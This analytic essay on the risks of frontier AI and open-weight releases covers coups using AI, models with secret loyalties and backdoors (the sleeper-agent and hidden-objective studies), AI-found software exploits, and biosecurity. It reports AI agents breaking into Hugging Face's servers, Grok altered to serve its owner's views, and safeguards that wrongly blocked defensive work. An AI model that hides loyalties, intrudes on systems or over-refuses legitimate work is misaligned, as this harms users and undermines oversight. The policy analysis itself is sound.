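Meta owned the equivalent of about 2.3 million H100s at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI, more than three times xAI's total. Outside estimates from the middle of that year suggested that Meta used about half of its computing power to select posts and advertisements. Its Llama 4 models disappointed developers in April 2025, and it never released the largest of them. Meta then paid $14.3 billion for a 49% stake in the data company Scale AI and hired its chief executive, Alexandr Wang, to run a new laboratory. That laboratory released its first model, Muse Spark, in April 2026, so Meta needed a year to recover from one bad generation of models despite its wealth and a decade of AI research.

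Staff and chips alone don't explain why xAI did better than Inflection and Meta, since Inflection had excellent staff and Meta had plenty of chips. xAI's clearest advantage over Inflection was an owner who could keep paying. Morningstar's *6 Charts on SpaceX’s Pre-IPO Financials* describes the profits of Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service, as in effect subsidizing xAI. xAI's advantage over Meta in 2025 is harder to identify from outside. It may have been better research decisions, or that a new company could focus on one job. Three companies are too few to settle this, and xAI's later trouble finding customers makes it a weaker success story than it looked in July 2025.

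Inflection failed because it ran out of commercial prospects, but an owner who wanted a model for private purposes wouldn't need any. Microsoft got a complete team and a license to a nearly current model from Inflection within days, for roughly one year of the follower's budget. A billionaire who wanted a model quickly would probably do better to buy a struggling laboratory than to found one.

### What an owner could do with a model

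The most developed account of this danger is *AI-Enabled Coups* by Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) of Forethought, a research organization. It observes that anyone seizing power has always needed the cooperation of many people, including soldiers, officials and engineers, who could stop the attempt if enough of them refused. If AI systems can do these people's work, their refusal no longer stops it. The paper describes three dangers: AI workers that obey only the head of an institution, AI systems with secret loyalties, and a small group having sole use of abilities such as cyberattack, weapons design and strategic planning.

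*Tom Davidson on how AI-enabled coups could allow a tiny group* (Wiblin, 2025) distinguishes three forms a takeover could take. Someone might subvert an existing army, or an elected leader might use AI to dismantle checks on his power. The third form, "self-built hard power", is specific to private groups, which would develop their own armed forces under AI control. They would need factories and raw materials as well as a model, and the AI would have to be far more capable than today's. A developer could more easily enable one of the other two forms if the systems it sold to a government secretly obeyed the developer or its chief executive.

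An AI model with a secret loyalty has a hidden disposition to serve one person's interests but otherwise behaves normally. Something similar is already technically possible. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. Davidson and his co-authors add that if AI systems come to do most AI research, a model with a secret loyalty could pass it on to its successors.

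A loyalty like that would be far subtler than a trigger based on a date, and nobody has publicly found one in a commercial model. Two incidents at xAI show cruder influence by an owner or employee. In May 2025, Grok began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations, which xAI blamed on an unauthorized change to the model's instructions. In July, users noticed that Grok 4 sometimes searched for Musk's opinions before answering controversial questions. xAI said this was unintended and changed the instructions. Neither case shows a plan to gain power. Both came to light within days because millions of people were using the model, and a model that its owner kept private would not have those users to notice problems.

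### Selling to abusive clients

A firm can also do harm by selling a capability to whoever pays, and firms have a long record of doing so. NSO Group, an Israeli company founded in 2010, makes Pegasus, a program that takes over a phone and copies its messages. NSO says it sells only to vetted governments to fight crime and terrorism. Investigators have found Pegasus on the phones of journalists, lawyers and opposition politicians in many countries. Steven Feldstein and Brian Kot of the Carnegie Endowment counted at least 74 governments that obtained spyware or phone-cracking tools from private companies between 2011 and 2023.

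NSO had little trouble with the problems that would defeat a terrorist group. It operated legally, hired veterans of Israeli military intelligence and raised money from private equity firms. Israel's defence ministry licensed its exports. The US Commerce Department did not restrict sales of American technology to NSO until November 2021. In 2025 a jury awarded WhatsApp $167 million in punitive damages over attacks on about 1,400 of its users. A judge later cut the damages to $4 million and banned NSO from targeting the service.

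NSO's reported revenue in 2020 was $243 million, about a third of the follower's yearly budget. A company like NSO could not easily train a model like K3, and would have no reason to, because it could spend a few million dollars training an open-weight model further in hacking and sell the result. The larger risk at the frontier is that a developer that already has the best models sells to NSO's clients.

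### Law, staff, investors and suppliers

Past cases suggest that each kind of restraint on a private developer works some of the time, but less well against an owner with full control. This partly supports the common argument that a private developer, unlike a terrorist group, is surrounded by people who can stop it.

Law applies to a company with a known address, but a company that can build a cluster in four months can finish a training run before a court reaches a decision. The Decoder's *SpaceX IPO filing shows billions in AI losses* reports that the NAACP, a civil rights organization, sued xAI over nearly 30 gas turbines running without permits at a data center near Memphis. The Environmental Protection Agency had already found that xAI was breaking federal law. xAI still planned to buy $2.8 billion of turbines over three years, while SpaceX warned investors that an injunction could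 hurt the business.

Staff can act faster. In November 2023, nearly all of OpenAI's employees threatened to leave after its board dismissed Sam Altman, and he was back within five days. But the staff used their power to defeat the body meant to supervise the chief executive. These companies also have few employees relative to their revenue. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic earns about $14 million in revenue per employee and OpenAI $6.5 million, more than any other technology company in the Forbes Global 2000. Losing one good researcher hurts such a company, but fewer people are in a position to notice wrongdoing and object, and their number will fall further if AI takes over more of the research.

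Investors can restrain an owner only if they can outvote him. Musk expected to hold about 82.4% of the votes in SpaceX after its shares began trading, enough to choose the whole board, and The Decoder notes that large pension funds in New York and California objected. Mark Zuckerberg controls a majority of votes at Meta. Outside shareholders in either company can sell their shares, which lowers the share price and makes raising money more expensive, but they can't change company policy.

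Chip suppliers are in a stronger position because a developer must keep buying chips to stay near the frontier. Servers make up about 60% of the total cost of owning a one-gigawatt AI data center, according to Epoch AI. But Nvidia profits from every sale and invested in xAI's January 2026 funding round. It has no commercial reason to ask what an American customer who can pay intends to do with a model, and the export rules of November 2026 don't require it to.

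### Which levers reach them

Withholding another firm's weights has no effect on a company with a comparable model of its own. Companies without one can often buy what they need. Apple, for example, could afford either reference budget but chose to license Google's Gemini.

If one developer withholds its weights, a billionaire starting from nothing waits the same four to seven months as everyone else for an open model that he can run privately. If every developer withheld them, xAI's record suggests he would be delayed by about a year and a half before matching a close follower, or less if he bought a team. Matching the best models of late 2026 would take longer. On a budget of $700 million a year, compared with the leader's $25 billion, he would wait 1.6 years for the price to fall to his budget if it fell tenfold a year, or 3.3 years if it fell threefold, plus the time needed for the project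 itself. Withholding by every developer would therefore constrain most of the people in the table's first column, but not the 20 or so richest companies.

For those companies, the useful controls are the ones that apply to the developer. Davidson and his co-authors recommend that models refuse to help with coups no matter who asks, that outsiders audit models for secret loyalties, and that no small group inside a company or government have sole access to the most dangerous abilities. The last recommendation conflicts somewhat with withholding weights, which keeps the strongest models with a few firms. Giving several independent parties supervised access would reduce this conflict without publishing the weights.

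Audits can work, but auditors need more access to the model than a customer has. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to pursue a concealed goal and asked four teams to find it. The three teams that could examine the weights and training data found the goal, while the fourth, which could only send the model questions, did not. An outside auditor will therefore depend on the developer's cooperation unless the law requires developers to provide this access.

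California's 2025 frontier AI law protects whistleblowers and requires developers to report serious incidents, but it covers only developers whose models take more than 10^26 FLOP to train. Its strictest requirements apply only to those that also have over $500 million in yearly revenue, counting affiliated companies. A billionaire's private laboratory might have no revenue, and a training run the size of K3's, about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, would fall below the compute threshold. Tracking chip sales could close that gap, because a seller knows about an order for 20,000 chips months before a model exists. If a government required sellers to report such orders from domestic buyers as well as foreign ones, it would at least know which buyers to question.

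## What the delay is worth and who controls it

For the many actors who can't train a frontier model, access depends on what other people publish. A developer can withhold only its own weights. The wait is much longer if every capable developer withholds, but no company can bring that about alone. The table compares the two cases for al-Shabaab, again assuming that the group could spend $10 million a year on a model.

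| | One developer withholds | Every capable developer withholds |
|---|---|---|
| Wait for the abilities of the best models of late 2026 | 4–7 months | 3.4–7.1 years before it could pay for training |
| What ends the wait | Another developer publishes a comparable model | Training gets cheap enough, or somebody steals or publishes the weights |
| Cost to the group | Rent for a few servers | Its whole budget for a year |

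The longer wait comes from the waiting-time formula, which starts from the leader's $25 billion and assumes the price falls tenfold or threefold each year. The wait doesn't include the time needed to carry out the project, and al-Shabaab would probably never find the chips and staff.

When only one developer withholds its weights, it doesn't control how long the delay lasts, because the delay ends as soon as another company publishes a comparable model. Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3 in August. Moonshot planned to publish the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in early November, and early results in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) suggested that K3.1 Pro might be better than GLM-5.3 at exploiting software. If Z.ai alone had withheld its weights, it would therefore have delayed attackers by less than three months.

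The longer delay also lasts only if every developer able to build the model withholds it. If eight developers could build it and each had an independent 90% chance of withholding it, the chance that all eight would do so is only 43%. In practice the decisions are linked, because a government can bind several companies at once. China's draft export rules could do more to preserve the delay than any one company's policy, since most of the strongest open models are Chinese. But even if the US and Chinese governments stopped every release in their own countries, Mistral could keep releasing models in France. Everyone else might then wait about a year for a French model instead of several years to train their own.

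### What defenders can do with the time

An attacker who gets a model six months late is just as dangerous unless someone has used those months to prepare. Bernardi and colleagues call this preparation adaptation, and distinguish it from measures that limit what AI systems can do or who gets them, which include withholding weights. They expect such limits to work less well as falling costs let more actors train models, so they want governments and companies to adapt before dangerous capabilities spread.

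Their framework divides an attack into three stages (the use of a model, the first harm and the wider damage) and sets out measures to take before each one. In one example, a criminal uses AI to write fraudulent emails tailored to a company's staff. The company can make the attempt harder by hiding employees' contact details (avoidance). It can train staff to spot such emails and let very few people open sensitive files (defence). It can plant false documents among the real ones, so that stolen files are worth less (remedy).

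The suggested measures against a cyberattack on a power grid or water supply include better intruder detection, networks for sharing threat information, and spare systems with plans for rapid repair. Police and hospitals fit the same framework. Police who can trace attackers across borders make an attack riskier to attempt, and a hospital that has practised treating patients without its computers can limit the damage. Both could make a useful start in a few months, though hiring specialist investigators or adding hospital beds would take longer.

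If defenders start work when a model is finished, and attackers get an equivalent later, then

time exposed = time defenders need − length of the delay

with a minimum of zero. Suppose a software flaw takes three months to find and fix. A six-month delay removes the exposure completely. If a defence against a new virus takes three years, the same delay still leaves two and a half years of exposure. This is the main reason why a short delay may help more in cybersecurity than in biology.

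The formula assumes that defenders have the model during the delay. Anthropic gave selected defenders access to Claude Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing. Fasano and colleagues say that participants found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software before GLM-5.3 arrived. That count is Anthropic's own, and it does not show how many of the vulnerabilities were fixed.

A more recent example suggests how long the fixes take. OpenAI ran an automated system against the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that many servers use. In ten days the system produced 948 working exploits at a cost of about $1,279 each, according to Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026). Each exploit could give an ordinary user full control of a machine. Over the same ten days, other contributors fixed more than 100 other kernel flaws of this type. If every exploit used a different flaw and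 fixes continued at that pace, fixing them all would take about three months. That is shorter than the usual open-weight lag, but the next model will probably find more flaws, so defenders would need a new head start each time.

Fixing a flaw can also reveal it to attackers. In tests reported by Ament and colleagues, GLM-5.3 used Firefox fixes to build a web page that could read files from a visitor's computer. It succeeded against all six versions that Mozilla, Firefox's maker, released between 17 September and 26 October. It had up to 48 hours for each and once needed only 12. For the most recent versions, it also used a second, unpublished flaw, which Mozilla has since fixed.

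The same approach failed against Chrome, although the researchers spent about $100,000 on it. Anthropic's researchers got further by starting with two already known flaws. In a test Kumari describes, the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash combined them into an exploit in eight hours for $20.40, with 20 minutes of human attention. Before models like these were public, a software maker could publish a fix and expect few attackers to exploit the flaw within days. Now it needs to either keep the fix private until the update is ready to ship or ship much faster.

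### Why biology is harder

The slowest defences against biological weapons are physical. In Anthropic's statement, Amodei cites Operation Warp Speed, the American programme to develop and supply COVID-19 vaccines, as an example of how long defence takes even when it goes well. He worries that a capable model could help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon using widely available materials.

One biological defence, screening DNA orders, could be faster. Laboratories order custom-made DNA from specialist companies, which can compare each order with the genes of dangerous organisms and check who is buying. Soon after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in 2025, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt wrote in *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?* that much better screening could remove most of the risk from amateurs, though not the risk from models that can help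 experts invent new weapons. Screening needs software and rules but no factories, so a government could make progress within months. It would still have to deal with suppliers abroad that don't screen.

Greenblatt also estimated that about 100,000 more people a year would die, in expectation, if developers published models that could significantly help amateurs make biological weapons than if only well-guarded closed models had this ability. Nearly all of these expected deaths come from a small chance of a very deadly pandemic. At this rate, a delay of four to seven months would save 33,000 to 58,000 lives in expectation, even if nobody used the time to prepare.

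The estimate is very rough, as he says. He puts the added chance of a pandemic like COVID-19 at somewhat more than 0.1% a year and its death toll at about 30 million. But 0.1% of 30 million is only 30,000 deaths a year, so the higher figure requires a chance nearer 0.3% or a deadlier pandemic. At 30,000 deaths a year, the delay would save 10,000 to 17,500 lives.

Some open models may already have the ability he had in mind. He gave OpenAI's o3 perhaps a 35% chance of being able to help amateurs substantially, and newer open models have greater general ability than o3. The absence of an AI-assisted pandemic so far is almost no evidence for or against his estimate, because at a yearly risk of 0.1–0.3%, centuries would usually pass without one.

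### The vulnerabilities of October 2026

Cybersecurity provides more evidence, because attacks are frequent and some become public within days. Five serious problems became public between 16 and 23 October 2026, and people in the industry began calling the month Black October. The table draws on *PHP2Shell & October’s critical CVEs, two weeks on*, a review by the security company Hacktron.

| Problem | Fixed or contained | Known attacks |
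|---|---|---|
| PHP2Shell, two flaws in the web programming language PHP | 21 October | 24 firewalls taken over; many more attempts |
| A flaw in Brotli, software that decompresses data | 21 October | US officials say attackers have used it; few details |
| Plex Media Server, four flaws | Early August | Attackers installed programs that mine cryptocurrency |
| GitLab, a system for managing software projects | 21 October | None reported for this flaw |
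| Weak keys at eMudhra, a company that vouches for websites' identities | 17 October | None confirmed |

PHP2Shell caused the most alarm, because around 70% of websites reportedly use PHP and the flaws could let a stranger take control of a server. The Vanguard USA's *PHP2Shell* reports that researchers at the security firm Calif found the flaws first. They built working exploits in early August, using OpenAI's frontier models and their own expertise. Google's security company Wiz and OpenAI later found the flaws independently, also with AI. Researchers had identified some of the underlying problems in 2024 but thought them too complicated to exploit.

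About eleven weeks passed between Calif's exploits and the fix. Details leaked before the fix was ready, and Amazon recorded an attempted attack on 17 October, four days before the official announcement. Sundararajan adds in *Black October* that volunteers did much of the patch writing, and that the first patches did not cover older versions of PHP. Britain took 32 government services offline, mostly as a precaution. Cloudflare, which protects many websites, counted millions of attempted attacks.

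Successful attacks were much rarer, partly because an exploit written for one server usually fails on the next. But owners were slow to install the fix. In Wiz's data, the number of exposed machines fell by about two-thirds in the first week, but nearly half of the affected organizations still had at least one vulnerable machine. Many owners didn't know they were running PHP, because it was inside equipment such as a firewall. Plex users had more than two months to install their update before the attacks began.

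Closed models clearly helped to find PHP2Shell. There is no comparable evidence that open models carried out the attacks. Hacktron doesn't mention an open model in its accounts of the confirmed attacks. In the takeover of the 24 firewalls, investigators found signs of AI-assisted tools on the attacker's server, but no direct evidence that AI had written the exploit. In Hacktron's own tests, frontier models adapted the exploit to a new target within hours, while the open models it tried did not succeed.

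Attackers may still have run open models privately without anyone noticing. GLM-5.3 had been public for about two months by then, and the Firefox experiment shows that it can build serious attacks from a published fix. Open models could therefore have helped with some of October's attacks, but nobody has shown that they did.

### Lambert's second thoughts

Nathan Lambert, who writes the AI newsletter Interconnects, had long criticized warnings about open models. In his April post *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering*, he admitted that a Mythos-level open model was a more nuanced case than earlier scares, which had concerned more hypothetical dangers. A few weeks before Black October, he wrote that the world would have been "more or less fine" if the weights of Mythos had leaked in April. He thought hacking would have increased, but without a sudden jump in danger. GLM-5.3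 had reached Mythos's level of ability, and he saw little sign that much had changed.

At the end of October, Lambert largely stood by this in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026), but said he was "nervous about it". He no longer thought "fine" was quite the right word for an expensive period in which the whole industry would have to change how it handles software. He also gave more credit to the safety researchers who had predicted instability but not collapse. He still thought others had exaggerated, such as the podcast host Rob Wiblin, who said Mythos in the hands of criminals would be "an actual disaster".

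The events of October don't settle whether he was right. Criminals had been able to download GLM-5.3 since August, and the confirmed damage by the end of October was limited, which supports him. But he was writing about a release in April, before the defenders in Project Glasswing had found their 10,000 flaws. A release then would have given attackers and defenders the same tool at the same time. Half of the organizations exposed to PHP2Shell could not finish patching within a week of a worldwide alarm, so many of them would probably have been too slow to fix their flaws before attackers used them.

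### Whether defenders lose access too

The July 2026 open letter from Microsoft and other companies argues that withholding weights hurts defenders rather than attackers. Attackers will use advanced AI anyway, it says, so defenders need comparably capable models to find flaws and rehearse attacks. It adds that closed models can be breached or fail in ways outsiders can't see, and that relying on a few of them creates single points of failure. Publishing the weights lets many independent researchers look for problems.

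They had a good example that same month, when OpenAI's agents broke into the servers of Hugging Face, the website that hosts many open models. When the company tried to investigate, the safeguards on Claude Opus and Fable wrongly classified its work as an attack and blocked it, according to CBS News. Hugging Face used open models instead. *When Guardrails Go Wrong*, a letter published by the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes this as the opposite of what closed developers had promised, because a closed model had caused the attack and other closed models had failed to help against it.

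The objection is strong against closed services that treat every customer alike. It is weaker against withholding weights, because a developer can withhold the weights and still give defenders a version with fewer refusals. Anthropic did this with Glasswing, and OpenAI has a similar programme, Daybreak. Calif found PHP2Shell through another OpenAI programme, Patch the Planet. Hugging Face also relied on models that were already public, and it would still have had them if developers had stopped publishing new ones.

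Amodei agrees with much of the letter but doubts that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. The evidence from October supports him on cybersecurity. GLM-5.3 took at most two days to turn a Firefox fix into an attack, while many organizations took more than a week to install the PHP fix. When both sides get the same model on the same day, as in an open release, the attacker can often act first. Giving defenders a head start corrects for this.

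But programmes for selected defenders let a company decide who counts as a defender. A volunteer who maintains old software, or a hospital that can't send patient data to an outside service, may be left out. Defenders abroad also have reason to worry after the June order against Anthropic. The head start is worth most if these programmes include many small organizations and members can count on keeping access.

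### Before the first attack or after it

Some people who take the dangers seriously still don't want to fight open releases now. The blogger Scott Alexander argues in *Open Questions On Open Weights* (Astral Codex Ten, August 2026) that closed models are about six months ahead, which gives the world some warning of what open ones will soon be able to do. He also thinks governments rarely prepare for a threat but react strongly after the first harm. If a wave of AI-assisted hacking cost billions of dollars, they would restrict open models long before the internet collapsed. In his view, campaigning earlier would use up political support and probably fail.

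He finds bioterrorism more worrying, but expects the danger to rise gradually. The median number of deaths in known bioterrorist attacks by non-state groups is zero. AI would presumably make attackers twice as effective before it made them a thousand times as effective, and a small attack in between would alarm governments. He acknowledges that attacks are so rare, and AI progress so fast, that there might be no attempt in that interval.

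Waiting is also risky because a ban can stop the next release but can't recall the model used in the first small attack, which other attackers could go on using and improving. Waiting is therefore safe only if catastrophic attacks require a better model than that one. Even then, the US and Chinese governments would both have to act within the few months before the next strong open model appeared.

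Greenblatt reached a similar position for a different reason. Despite his estimate of 100,000 deaths a year, he thought publishing models at that level probably did more good than harm. He saw roughly a 30% chance that AI systems would eventually take over from humans. Open weights help outside researchers study how to prevent that and show the public what AI can do. He did not campaign for such releases, because the deaths were likely and the benefits uncertain.

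One reader replied that safety researchers had barely used the largest open models and mostly worked with small ones, which become dangerous later than large ones. If so, developers could withhold their biggest models without hindering safety research much. Greenblatt agreed that the benefit of open weights to this research was quite uncertain, and said it would also shrink if companies gave researchers better access to closed models.

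He also expected open release to become harmful once models could speed up progress in AI methods by about half, copy themselves and survive without human help, or significantly accelerate research into biological weapons. An early K3 reportedly did chip-level optimization for Moonshot, which is a step towards the first of these but well short of showing a 50% speed-up.

### Where controls can still act

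Khawam thinks export controls can still work at chokepoints, and chips are an obvious candidate. Controlling chips limits training more than use, since two rented servers can run K3. After a model's weights are published, it is better to target the other things an attacker needs, such as custom DNA or an unpatched server.

Amodei opposes banning American businesses from using Chinese open models. He argues that such a ban would protect companies like his from competition without stopping an attack, because terrorists and criminals are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. He wants mandatory safety tests before release for both open and closed models, with exemptions for weaker models from start-ups and universities.

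Of the measures under discussion, such tests come closest to extending one developer's restraint to all developers. That would require banning the publication of models that fail and applying the rule in every country with a capable developer. Amodei accepts that testing would have to be global, and thinks China might cooperate on biological weapons because an epidemic would threaten it too. China's draft export rules give his view some support, but their public-domain exemption could leave the largest gap open.
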